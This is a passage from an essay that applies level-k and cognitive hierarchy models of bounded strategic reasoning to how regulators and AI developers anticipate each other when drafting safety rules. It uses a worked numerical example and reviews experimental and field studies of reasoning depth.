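If the product of the slopes exceeds 1 in absolute value, further reasoning moves players away from the equilibrium. Suppose the regulator reacts more strongly to voluntary effort and wants r = 80 − 1.5d. The product is then −1.2 and the equilibrium rule is 36.4. Regulators at levels 1 and 2 still choose 80. Those at levels 3 and 4 expect an effort of 64, which would call for a rule of −16, so they choose no rule. Developers who foresee no rule build nothing, so regulators at levels 5 and 6 choose 80 again.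 Without the floor at zero, each swing would be 20% larger than the one before. A legislature known to drop bills as soon as companies make promises comes closest to this case.

#### What a mismatch costs

The next table shows how far each rule is from the one the regulator would have wanted if it had known what developers were building.

| Regulator | Developers at level 1 (80 needed) | Developers at level 2 or 3 (48 needed) | Developers at level 4 or 5 (60.8 needed) |
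|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2, sets 80 | Exact | 32 too strict | 19.2 too strict |
| Level 3 or 4, sets 48 | 32 too lenient | Exact | 12.8 too lenient |
| Level 5, sets 60.8 | 19.2 too lenient | 12.8 too strict | Exact |
| Equilibrium, sets 57.1 | 22.9 too lenient | 9.1 too strict | 3.7 too lenient |

A level-3 regulator facing level-1 developers sets 48 where 80 was needed, because it assumes they prepared for a strict rule when they expected no rule and prepared nothing. A level-1 regulator facing level-2 developers sets 80 where 48 was enough, which burdens companies that had already prepared. Each regulator misses by 32, so the level-3 regulator does no better here, and deeper reasoning helps only if it fits how deeply the other side reasons.

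A real law can apply to companies that reason to different depths. A large developer with a policy team may have followed a bill for a year, while a newcomer with plenty of computing power may never have read one. Officials who assume every company reasons like the large developer will probably expect too much foresight from the newcomer.

Simulations with software agents also suggest that deeper reasoning has limited value. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes work by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents that reasoned to different depths played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated in turns. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought no significant benefit. Those agents were much simpler than today's language models, and the result may not carry over to other games.

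### Expecting a mix of opponents

In the level-k model, a level-3 regulator believes that every developer is at level 2. In practice, officials are more likely to expect that some developers have thought about the bill and others haven't. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that a player who thinks k steps expects the others to be spread across all lower levels. The player is still overconfident, because they believe nobody else thinks as far ahead, but they know the correct proportions among those who think less.

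The share of players who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). In this distribution, f(k) divided by f(k − 1) equals τ/k, so each further step becomes rarer relative to the one before. Camerer and his co-authors think this plausible because working memory limits how many steps a person can hold in mind. They suggest τ = 1.5, based on experiments. With that average, 22% of players think no steps, 33% think one, 25% two, 13% three and about 7% more than three.

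A k-step player assumes that no one else is at level k or above and rescales the shares of the lower levels so that they add up to 100%. A level-3 regulator then expects 28% of developers at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2. Developers at levels 0 and 1 build nothing. Those at level 2 see a 40% chance of no rule and a 60% chance of a rule of 80, so they expect a rule of 48 on average and build 38.4. The regulator therefore expects an average effort of 11.9 and sets a rule of about 74.

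| Level | Rule, level-k | Rule, cognitive hierarchy | Effort, level-k | Effort, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 48 | 74.0 | 64 | 46.3 |
| 4 | 48 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| 5 | 60.8 | 71.0 | 38.4 | 48.5 |

The swings have disappeared, because a player who expects a mix of levels changes only part of its forecast when it adds one more level. Mismatches are also smaller. A rule of 74 is 6 points too lenient if developers build nothing and 13 points too strict if they are at level 2, compared with 32 points in either direction in the level-k model.

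But as the regulator reasons further, the rule settles at about 71, not at the equilibrium of 57.1, because more than half of developers are at level 0 or 1 and build nothing. A regulator that knew the true proportions would be right to ignore the equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues point out that players in their model form more accurate beliefs as they reason further, whereas level-k players form less accurate ones. They also note that in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market, players at even and odd levels do opposite things under the pure level-k version.

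An average is more reliable when there are many developers. There are few frontier developers, so the actual mix could easily be far from 28, 41 and 31%. With a single developer, the percentages become the probabilities that it is of each type, and 74 is a compromise that doesn't exactly suit any type.

In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) tested whether people expect a mix of players by having one group play games and another predict what the first had done. Participants often expected a few naive players and some who best responded to them, which supports the cognitive hierarchy over the assumption that everyone stops at the same level.

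The two models are also the ends of a single scale. In *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a level-k player gives each lower level h a weight proportional to p^(k−h) × f(h). If p is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on the level just below, as in the level-k model. If p is 1, the weights are those of the cognitive hierarchy. At p = 0.5, the level-3 regulator in the drafting example would set a rule of about 67, compared with 48 in the level-k model and 74 in the cognitive hierarchy.

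### When the stakes decide how far a player thinks

In both of these models, a player's depth is fixed before the game starts, and a player can't imagine an opponent who thinks further than it does. Alaoui and Penta (2014) change both assumptions in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model, a player takes another step of reasoning if the value of the step is at least as great as the mental effort it takes. The effort depends on the player's ability, and the value depends on the payoffs.

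Suppose each step of reasoning takes a regulator effort worth 200, and it values the first step at 1,000, the second at 500, the third at 250 and the fourth at 125. It stops after three steps because the fourth is worth less than the effort. If the stakes are four times as high, the values become 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500, 250 and 125, so it takes five steps. If it also believes that developers stop one step earlier, it changes its rule from 48 to 60.8, even though its ability and its opponents are the same.

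*Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2013) describes players as behaving as if they weighed the effort of each further step of reasoning against its value, though they need not do so consciously. That value can't be what the player would learn from the step, because the player hasn't thought it through yet, so a regulator might stop just before the step that would have changed its mind.

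How many steps a player can reason is separate from how many it believes others have taken. A regulator that can take five steps but believes developers have taken only one will expect them to build nothing, and the right response to that is to set 80. If it believes they have taken two, it will set 48. A regulator that can take only three steps and suspects that developers have taken six can't work out what they will do, so it uses all three of its own steps and sets 48.

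One side's stakes can also matter to the other side. Higher fines give developers more reason to study a bill closely, so a regulator that understands this should expect them to reason further. Alaoui and Penta tested their predictions with a game in which players name a number from 11 to 20, receive that many tokens, and win a large bonus if their number is one less than their opponent's. Participants chose as if they had reasoned further when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated.

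A choice doesn't show whether ability or belief produced it. A regulator that sets 80 may be unable to think further, or it may have decided that developers aren't thinking. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) separates the two explanations with a "tutorial method". The experimenters explain the logic of the game to a player, who then plays against people who haven't had the explanation. The tutorial should make no difference if the player's choice depended only on a low opinion of the opponents, so a changed choice means that the player's own understanding was the limit. This was true of a large share of the students tested when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated.

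A briefing for a legislature on how developers are likely to anticipate a bill can help officials who hadn't thought about it. Officials who had already considered the point and concluded that developers weren't paying attention would instead need evidence of what developers are doing, such as hiring for compliance work or changing safety tests since the draft came out.

### When errors grow with depth

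Players in all the models so far calculate perfectly until they stop. A real player's reasoning is more likely to become unreliable before it stops. A regulator may be fairly sure of its own decision, less sure of how a developer will reason, and mostly guessing about how the developer imagines the regulator's reasoning. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) presents the quantal hierarchy, a model in which this happens because a player's mental resources run down.

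The model has two parameters, β and γ. β is the amount of resources a player brings to its own decision. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction that remains after each further step of reasoning, so β × γ^k is left at depth k. It also represents how well the player thinks others reason. If γ is 1, the player believes they reason as well as it does, and if γ is 0, it believes they choose at random. Players with more resources pick better options more often, according to the same kind of exponential formula as the imitation rule.

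Suppose a player has two options, one of them better by 10 units, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. The player picks the better one 88% of the time. When it imagines its opponent facing a similar choice, it gives the opponent a 73% chance of choosing the better option. When it imagines the opponent imagining the player, the figure is 62%, and one step further it is 56%, close to chance. At some depth the payoffs make no noticeable difference to the predicted choice, so the reasoning stops without a preset limit.

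Evans and Prokopenko illustrate the role of γ with a player who asks an automatic judge for a percentage of a pie. The judge rejects any request above 50. A player with unlimited resources who understands this asks for 49. A player with the same resources but γ = 0 treats the judge's decision as random and asks for all 100. A regulator that made the second player's mistake would write the strictest rule it could, because it would think developers were as likely to comply as to resort to paperwork, however strict the rule.

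They fitted five models to data from four kinds of games (market entry, guessing, bargaining and a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to end it) and tested the models on data they had held back. The quantal hierarchy had the best average rank, at 1.37, followed by quantal response equilibrium (1.75), the cognitive hierarchy (3.2), level-k (4.12) and the usual equilibrium (4.55). Level-k was at a disadvantage because they fitted a single level to all players, whereas researchers who use it usually allow for several. In quantal response equilibrium, players make errors but predict each other's errors correctly, and there is no limit on their depth of reasoning. It predicted best in five of the six guessing-game datasets, so errors may explain at least as much of what people do as the number of reasoning steps they take.

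### A public firm against a private one

The formal model most similar to the drafting example comes from the economics of public companies. In *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, Yi and Wei (2024) study a market with two suppliers, such as two power generators. One is a private firm that tries to maximize profit, and the other is a public firm that tries to maximize total benefit to society. Both are level-k players, and each chooses how much to produce without seeing the other's choice. The price falls as total output rises, and the public firm can't produce more than its capacity.

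Yi and Wei prove that society does best when the public firm reasons exactly one level deeper than the private firm. Moving the public firm's level further from that point, in either direction, never helps society and often hurts it. The table applies their formulas to a private firm at level 1, which produces 0.20. The public firm has a capacity of 0.70, and the ideal total output is 0.75.

| Public firm's level | Its output | Total output | Compared with the ideal |
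|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.550 | 0.200 too little |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.175 too little |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.750 | Exact |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.763 | 0.013 too much |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.100 too much |
| Very high | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.150 too much |

A public firm that reasons a great many steps ahead produces too much because it expects its rival to foresee large public output and cut its own to 0.025. The actual rival does not foresee this and still produces 0.20. Consumers gain from the lower price, but the extra output costs more to produce than it is worth to them. The loss to society is modest, at about 4% of the possible benefit in the bottom row and about 7% in the top row.

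Who gains from deeper reasoning thus depends on which firm does it. Society can do better than in equilibrium only if the public firm reasons at least as far ahead as the private one, and whether it does then depends on the public firm's capacity. In the table, the level-2 public firm reaches the ideal, while the equilibrium total is 0.725. A private firm that reasons only a little way ahead helps here, because it doesn't foresee how much the public firm will produce and so doesn't cut back. Yi and Wei also tried different ways of dividing seven levels between the two firms. When the public firm had little capacity, the best of these put the private firm at level 1 and the public firm at level 6.

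A public firm that knows nothing about how many steps its rival reasons keeps its worst loss smallest by choosing the output a level-2 player would choose. Yi and Wei found that it would do only slightly better if it knew that the rival's level came from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. In the drafting example, the same kind of calculation gives a rule of 64, halfway between the 48 and 80 that suit developers who reason to different depths. That rule can miss by at most 16 points, half the largest possible miss of the level-1 or level-3 rule.

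They also find that when both firms reason to the same depth, a public firm may serve society better by giving some weight to its rival's profit if its own capacity is small, or by working against that profit if its capacity is large. Changing the firm's aim in this way partly offsets mistaken forecasts. In equilibrium forecasts are correct, so the public firm can't do better than aim for the public good. Rogoff's argument for appointing officials who care less about the burden of a rule had a different basis, which was that a government would want to break its promises.

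By definition, the best response to a level-k opponent is to reason one level further, and this holds for regulators too. But in the drafting example, the penalty for going deeper doesn't grow steadily. Against level-1 developers, a level-3 regulator misses by 32, while a level-5 regulator misses by only 19.2. The market differs because both firms produce less when they expect more from the other, so their choices move steadily towards equilibrium without overshooting. A regulator also doesn't compete with developers to supply safety, so the market would be a closer match for a government that trained its own models.

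Yi and Wei assume that the firms choose at the same time. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, let two private firms choose when to move as well as how much to produce. With a realistic average number of thinking steps, the Stackelberg outcome no longer occurs. Some firms delay, while others commit early but to producing less than a Stackelberg leader would. If regulators resemble these firms, a regulator that moves first may not take full advantage of its lead, because it can't count on developers to respond as the Stackelberg model requires.

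### Where the reasoning starts

Every number in the drafting example follows from the assumption that level 0 is zero. Critics of these models object that the results depend on level 0, which the modeller chooses. Camerer and colleagues themselves call random choice at level 0 a "placeholder assumption".

The drafting example supports the objection. Suppose level 0 is 50 for both sides, the average of a random choice on the scale from 0 to 100.

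| Level | Rule, starting from 0 | Rule, starting from 50 | Effort, starting from 0 | Effort, starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 64 | 44 |
| 3 | 48 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| 4 | 48 | 56 | 38.4 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 38.4 | 44.8 |

With a starting point of 50, all the rules lie between 55 and 60, and a level-1 regulator is slightly too lenient instead of far too strict. The largest mismatch falls from 32 points to 5. The cognitive hierarchy is also sensitive to the starting point, and its level-3 regulator now sets about 58 instead of 74. The equilibrium and the rate at which level-k players approach it don't depend on the starting point. The distance from equilibrium still changes sign and shrinks to 40% of its size every two levels, but it is small to begin with.

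Yi and Wei's advice to behave like a level-2 player also depends on their assumption that the level-0 public firm produces half its capacity. If it produced nothing instead, a level-2 public firm would produce 0.375 in the example above, but the safest output would still be 0.55.

A modeller who can choose the level-0 behaviour after seeing the result can explain almost any result. A rule of 48 could come from a level-3 regulator that started from zero, or from a level-1 regulator that took developers' present effort to be 64. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, write that inferring depth from a choice the researcher has already labelled as deep is essentially circular. They also cite Hargreaves Heap and colleagues as suggesting that level-0 behaviour may vary with the structure of the game, so a starting point that fits one game may not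 fit another.

Their own remedy is to measure how long people take to choose. In two kinds of games, choices that the theory assigns to higher levels did take longer, which is evidence that people actually reason in steps. But higher rewards led to deeper choices in less time, so we can't rank players by time alone when they have different amounts at stake. Measuring a legislature this way would be harder, because a bill can be pending for months without anyone thinking about it.

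Another remedy is to use games in which the starting point hardly matters. In the game with numbers from 11 to 20, a level-1 player names 19 whether it expects its opponent to name 20 or to choose at random. In rule-making the starting point matters, so a researcher would have to find out what officials and developers assume before they think strategically. One way is to ask drafters, before they write anything, what they believe developers are doing now.

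Alaoui and Penta call this first assumption an anchor. If both sides start from an equilibrium, further reasoning will not move either of them. Otherwise their reasoning may approach an equilibrium or cycle, depending on the game. Zero was a reasonable anchor for frontier AI rules a few years ago, when no such law existed and companies had published no safety frameworks. By December 2026, California's law had been in force for most of a year, and both sides probably started from something like it when they thought about the next state's bill. Large swings are therefore more likely for rules without a precedent, such as the proposed limits on AI that designs its own successors.

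## How many steps people, firms and officials reason

How far a draft rule misses its goal depends on how many steps of reasoning the people involved take. Economists have measured that number among students for thirty years, and later among company managers, but they have studied officials much less.

### Students in the laboratory

In the number-guessing game, whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess wins. Nagel (1995) ran it in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* with 166 people in ten groups, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks a round. The fraction was 1/2 in three groups, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in the other three.

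Nagel used the clusters in people's choices to infer how many steps they had reasoned. Starting from 50, one and two steps lead to 33 and 22 if the fraction is 2/3, and to 25 and 12.5 if it is 1/2. In both cases, almost half of the first-round choices fell near one of those two numbers, and nobody chose the equilibrium of zero. Across all ten groups, only 6 to 10% of choices corresponded to three or more steps. The clusters moved when the fraction changed, which suggests that people were calculating rather than just picking numbers they liked.

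Stopping after two steps was also close to the best choice. In the 2/3 groups the average was about 37, so the ideal number was about 25, and a player who had reasoned all the way to zero would have lost.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Where the fraction was below 1, choices fell towards zero, although the most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Nagel explains the fall with a simpler rule. Players who had aimed too high, relative to the last average, aimed lower the next time, and players who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the changes fit this rule. Likewise, a regulator whose rules improve from year to year may be correcting its last mistake without getting better at predicting developers.

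Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* so that each choice would correspond more clearly to a number of steps of reasoning. Each player asked for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and received it, plus another 20 if the request was exactly one less than the other player's.

The players were economics students at Tel Aviv University. Almost all played just one of three versions, which the researchers assigned at random. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the other, every number below 20 pays 17 shekels plus any bonus, so going from 19 to 18 or from 18 to 17 costs nothing. The table shows the percentage of players who made each choice.

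| Choice | Steps of reasoning | Basic game (108 players) | 20 more attractive (72 players) | Further steps free (53 players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or more, or a guess | 20 | 7 | 16 |

Afterwards, the students explained their choices in writing. In the basic game, those who had picked 11 to 16 often said they had guessed, and only one described four steps of reasoning. Few went past three steps even when further steps were free, so cost can't explain why they stopped. Arad and Rubinstein think people stop at three because they don't expect others to take more than two.

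Students who played the version that made 20 more attractive were presumably as able as the rest, yet nearly half of them reasoned just one step. They probably expected more of their opponents to ask for 20. Alaoui and Penta cite several other experiments in which changing people's beliefs also changed their measured levels of reasoning.

### Managers entering telephone markets

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. New companies had to choose which cities to enter at about the same time as their rivals, and a city that looked attractive to all of them could become crowded. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, used these choices to estimate how many steps the managers had reasoned. In the 234 mid-sized cities they studied, an average of 25 companies were licensed to enter each city and two entered.

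Goldfarb and Xiao used a cognitive hierarchy model to infer how many steps managers reasoned. A level-0 manager enters any city that would be profitable without competitors. A level-1 manager expects every rival to do that, and so avoids the attractive cities. Managers at higher levels realise that some rivals will stay away, and they predict the competition more accurately. Goldfarb and Xiao then estimated how the average number of steps varied with a manager's background.

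The average for 1998 was about 2.6 steps, compared with the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest from experiments. At that average, 27% of managers took no step or one step, and 12% took five or more. Having five years of experience rather than one was associated with a 26% higher average. Among managers with little experience, a degree in economics or business was associated with an average about 40% higher. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Attending a highly selective university was associated with a 7% higher average, but Goldfarb and Xiao found no such link in an earlier version of the study, so this result may not be robust.

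Managers who ran subsidiaries of larger telecommunications companies appeared to reason fewer steps ahead than other managers, although they had more experience. Goldfarb and Xiao suspect that these managers had less incentive to be careful because the parent company could cover their losses. If so, part of the difference that the model attributes to depth of reasoning comes from incentives.

By 2002 the average had risen to 4.35, after more than half of the companies licensed in 1998 had failed or lost their independence. Companies whose managers had reasoned further in 1998 were more likely to survive. Goldfarb and Xiao don't settle whether the average rose because weaker companies left, because the remaining managers learned, or both. They also warn that the later figure is hard to compare with the first because companies could by then see where their rivals were.

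Experienced managers might also have faced fewer competitors because rivals avoided them. Goldfarb and Xiao acknowledge that their method assumes rivals did not do this. Their finding that managers' experience and education no longer predicted survival once companies had entered a market partly supports that assumption. These qualities therefore seem to have helped mainly with choosing where to enter.

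### Bidders in the Texas electricity market

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) could calculate companies' costs, which entry decisions don't show. They studied power producers in Texas, which sold most of their electricity through contracts. An hourly auction covered the difference between planned and actual demand. They used 99 of these auctions, held between August 2002 and January 2003.

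Hortaçsu and colleagues knew the producers' costs, so they could work out what a producer would bid at each level of reasoning and see which level came closest to its real bids. A level-0 producer offers nothing beyond what its contracts require. A level-1 producer believes all its rivals are level-0, so it expects little competition and asks high prices. At higher levels, producers expect more competition and offer more power at lower prices.

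Size was the strongest predictor of how many steps a producer reasoned, and managers' education had a smaller effect. One small producer had nearly 400 megawatts of spare capacity but offered only 35, at relatively high prices. Reliant, one of the two largest, was the only producer to make more than half of the extra profit available from the auction. The others gave up substantial profit, since the available gain over a year ranged from about $4 million to $37 million, depending on the producer.

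The producers seem to have learned little from experience. The market had held 8,760 hourly auctions before the study period began, and information on rivals' recent bids was public. Yet producers offered essentially the same amount of power in the second year as in the first.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also tested the model on a two-month outage at a nuclear plant, which everyone could see and which gave the remaining producers more power over prices. Producers that the model had placed at higher levels adjusted their bids accordingly, while those at lower levels did not. Even when estimated without data from the outage, the model predicted profits during those months better than one in which every producer makes its best bid. This makes it less likely that the levels only describe producers' past bidding habits.

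The study can't fully explain why size matters. A large producer can afford a bidding department, but it also gains more from a good bid, and in Alaoui and Penta's model higher stakes alone would make it reason further. The estimated levels also depend on what the study assumes a level-0 producer does. Hortaçsu and colleagues based this assumption on how some producers actually bid. Pakes (2017), discussing an early version in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, said that the approach needed detailed assumptions that nobody had tested before, but that research on the question had to start somewhere.

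### What people make of silence

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold one. Studios want good reviews, so a film released without any is probably bad. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) tested whether audiences drew this conclusion, using about 1,300 widely released films. Withheld films earned 10 to 30% more at the US box office than similar films that critics had seen, and their audiences tended to be disappointed. An earlier version of the paper found no such advantage abroad or in DVD sales, where people could usually read reviews before choosing.

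A moviegoer who takes no step of reasoning assumes a film without reviews is average. One who considers why the studio withheld it from critics expects a worse one. In a second paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), Brown and his co-authors estimated how many steps moviegoers reason from how much they overrated withheld films. The estimates were close to those from laboratory experiments. Box-office totals don't identify individual moviegoers, so they can't show whether education or experience made anyone more sceptical. The estimates also depend on how similar the reviewed films were to the withheld ones. Studios may withhold films whose fans ignore critics, and those films might have sold well anyway.

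The experiment in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) avoids this problem. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

If the receiver treats silence as average and guesses 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 do best to stay silent. A receiver who realises this guesses 1.5, so a sender with a 2 now prefers to report it. Once the receiver realises this too, they guess 1 after silence, and hiding the number no longer helps anyone. This is Milgrom's argument, and with five numbers it takes only a few steps.

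Senders in the experiment reported high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough and guessed too high when the sender said nothing. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and they hid low numbers because they correctly expected to benefit. The receivers' mistake was clearest when they didn't learn the true number after each round.

Voluntary transparency about AI models depends on officials, customers and reporters assuming the worst when a developer says nothing. If they don't, a developer with poor test results gains by keeping quiet. The receivers in this experiment knew that the sender had something to report, and many still guessed too high. People also rarely get feedback on AI models, because they may find out what a silent developer knew only after an inspection or an incident. Transparency is therefore more useful if the law lists the results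 that developers must publish and requires them to state publicly when they have not run a test. An official who reads many safety reports may be more sceptical than a student in an experiment, but most customers probably won't be.

### Judging a policy as if behaviour will stay the same

People who choose a policy can similarly misjudge how others will respond to it. Suppose two rival developers can each build safely or cut corners. In this invented example, a proposed rule would reduce a developer's payoff by 2 through paperwork if it builds safely, and by 6 through paperwork and fines if it cuts corners.

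| | Both build safely | Both cut corners | One cuts corners, the other builds safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 10 each | 6 each | 13 and 3 |
| With the rule | 8 each | 0 each | 7 and 1 |

Without the rule, each developer earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. With the rule, each earns more by building safely, so both end up with 8. The rule therefore benefits both developers, apart from any benefit to the public. But someone who expects them to keep cutting corners thinks the rule will reduce each developer's earnings from 6 to 0, and opposes it.

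*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) reports an experiment in which a majority of participants voted against policies that would have left them better off once everyone had adjusted. They also supported policies with immediate benefits that later hurt them. Participants underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour, and the researchers showed that this mistake helped cause the bad votes.

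Voters and legislators have many chances to make both mistakes with AI rules. They may undervalue an outside audit because its cost is obvious as soon as someone proposes it, while much of its benefit comes from developers being more careful when they expect one. A threshold based on training compute can look more effective than it is to someone who assumes that developers will go on training models as they do now.

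### Experiments with policy elites

Most participants in these experiments were students, who don't negotiate for a living. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, compared 509 students with 92 people from the US policy elite. They measured how well participants anticipated others' responses in strategic games, and asked whether they would ratify various trade agreements. Participants who anticipated others better were more likely to favour ratification, and this skill made twice as much difference as adding an enforcement mechanism to the agreement. The pattern was similar among elites and students.

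How far ahead officials look may therefore affect which rules they want, as well as how well they predict the response. The trade agreements were hypothetical, though, and people who are good at such games may differ from others in many ways that affect their opinion of a treaty.

Many of the same researchers also had 102 policy and business elites play a bargaining game in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. The elites, who had an average of 21 years of experience, rejected low offers more often than students or the general public. The more experienced elites also demanded more. Seeing that a small sum is better than nothing takes no foresight, so the elites probably refused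 low offers because they considered them unfair, or out of habit from real negotiations, where a reputation for accepting little is a disadvantage.

### How much carries over to AI rules

None of these studies tested people who write AI rules or train frontier models. Yi and Wei, for example, calculate how far a public planner should reason, but they don't measure how far real planners do. If anyone has measured how far AI regulators or developers reason, the result is not widely known.

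There are reasons to expect regulators and developers to reason more steps ahead than laboratory subjects do. Students in experiments decide alone within minutes, while a legislature has staff, holds hearings and can spend a year on a bill. Large developers employ people to follow such bills. The two sides also meet repeatedly, so each can ask the other what it plans to do, although it can't always believe the answer. The telephone managers, who were making important decisions for their companies, appeared to reason about one step further than people usually do in experiments.

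An organisation doesn't always act on its best analysis. A committee's staff may predict exactly how developers will get around a requirement, and the members may pass it anyway because it was the only version with enough votes. The law will then look as if nobody had anticipated how developers would respond.

Experience also helps less when the technology changes. Nagel's players improved because they played the same game four times in less than an hour. Officials who learned how developers responded to a threshold on training compute then faced models that gain capability from computing during use. The Texas producers changed little even over thousands of nearly identical auctions, so regulators and developers probably won't learn much from a handful of AI laws alone.

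Telephone companies improved as a group, perhaps partly because those that judged badly failed. An AI developer can fail too, but a legislature that misjudges developers stays in place, and voters usually replace its members for other reasons.

If size matters for AI developers as it did in Texas, rules will tend to surprise newcomers more than established companies. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated that raising the least strategic producers to the middle level of strategic reasoning would make the market 9 to 16% more efficient, while improving those already in the middle would add less. They also simulated mergers in which a large producer took over a small one's bidding, and efficiency rose even though the market became more concentrated. A small developer could get some of the same benefit without a merger by hiring a law firm that has followed the bill from the start.

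Laboratory results may be most useful for predicting how the general public will react. Millions of people read about AI safety reports and bills without studying them, much as moviegoers choose a film without researching it. Developers and legislators who want public support therefore have good reason to expect the public to think one or two steps ahead.

### Why the record of a negotiation rarely shows depth

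Depth of reasoning is hard to infer from drafts, comments and lobbying reports because very different reasoning can produce the same draft. Suppose a regulator proposes a rule of strictness r = 70, and developers will deliver 80% of whatever the final rule requires. As in the earlier drafting example, the regulator wants a lower r the more safety effort d it expects.

| Explanation | Rule the regulator wants | Effort it expects | Draft |
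|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores how developers will respond | 70 − 0.5d | 0 | 70 |
| It predicts the response correctly but has stricter aims | 98 − 0.5d | 56 | 70 |
| It has private information that developers are struggling with safety | 80 − 0.5d | 20 | 70 |

Someone who sees only the draft can't tell these regulators apart. The regulator might also want 60 and have added 10 to concede later, or it might have drafted in a hurry and miscalculated. Evans and Prokopenko's model allows for errors at every step of reasoning. If people do make such errors, a bad forecast is weak evidence that someone stopped reasoning early.

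In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. When it leaked, safety groups objected strongly and the company promised changes. Anthropic may have failed to predict this reaction, predicted it but judged the votes worth the objections, or never expected the groups to see that version. Each explanation implies a different depth of reasoning, and the bill's text is consistent with all three.

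Hortaçsu and colleagues faced the same problem in Texas, where a high bid could mean either high costs or a poor prediction of rivals. They could separate the two because they had data on costs. Outsiders studying AI rules have little equivalent data, which would be independent estimates of what safety measures cost developers and a record of what officials wanted before they considered anyone's response.

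Events that change how developers will respond, but not what officials want, can also help researchers work out how far a regulator reasons. If a court limited fines, for example, everyone might expect developers to deliver only half of what a rule requires. The regulator that predicts responses correctly would then raise its draft from 70 to 78.4 and expect an effort of 39.2. The one that ignores responses would stay at 70. The third regulator's choice would depend on whether the ruling changed its view of the developers, so a researcher would still need to know what it believed. The nuclear outage in Texas provided a similar test, although researchers there had 99 auctions to study rather than one bill.

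The most direct evidence would be forecasts that each side writes down in advance. Before a draft rule comes out, regulators could state what they expect developers to do, and developers could state what rule they expect. Researchers could keep the answers sealed until the rule has been in force for a year. They could also ask each side what it thinks the other expects of it, because a simple forecast can be right by luck or because someone copied it from a colleague. Participants should also explain their answers, as in the Tel Aviv experiment.

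Some of this material may already exist in internal memos that agencies and companies write about how the other side will react. Researchers could obtain these memos through archives, lawsuits or public-records requests. But officials who expect their memos to be published may leave out their frankest predictions. Confidential interviews might fill some of the gaps if researchers conduct them soon after a decision, before people know how it turned out.

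## Rules that work when parties look only a few steps ahead

If nobody can tell how far ahead developers and officials reason, a regulator can try to write rules that depend less on this. Several features of a rule reduce how many predictions someone has to get right, though each has a drawback.

### Fixing the text before developers build

In the drafting example, the regulator missed the rule it would have wanted by up to 32 points because developers were building while it was still writing. Now suppose the regulator publishes a final rule of 57.1 before developers start. They deliver 80% of what a rule requires, so they build 45.7, and 57.1 is the rule the regulator wants for that level of effort. Developers can read the rule instead of predicting it, so the number of steps ahead they reason no longer affects the result.

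The regulator still has to look one step ahead itself. If it ignores how developers will respond and publishes 80, it misses its target by 32 again. But a rough forecast is good enough. A regulator that wrongly expects developers to deliver only 60% of the requirement publishes 61.5 and misses by about 6.

A fixed text can become outdated. Suppose that after publication, AI models turn out to be more dangerous than expected, and the regulator now wants r = 100 − 0.5d. Developers have built 45.7, so the right rule is now 77.1, and the fixed rule is 20 points too lenient. A regulator that had waited would have seen the danger, but it would have had to guess what developers had built. Fixing the text early is therefore better when officials expect changes in the technology to make the rule wrong by less than their own forecasting errors would. For frontier AI, the choice is close. OpenAI released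 o1 about six weeks after the AI Act came into force, and the model exposed a gap in the Act's compute threshold.

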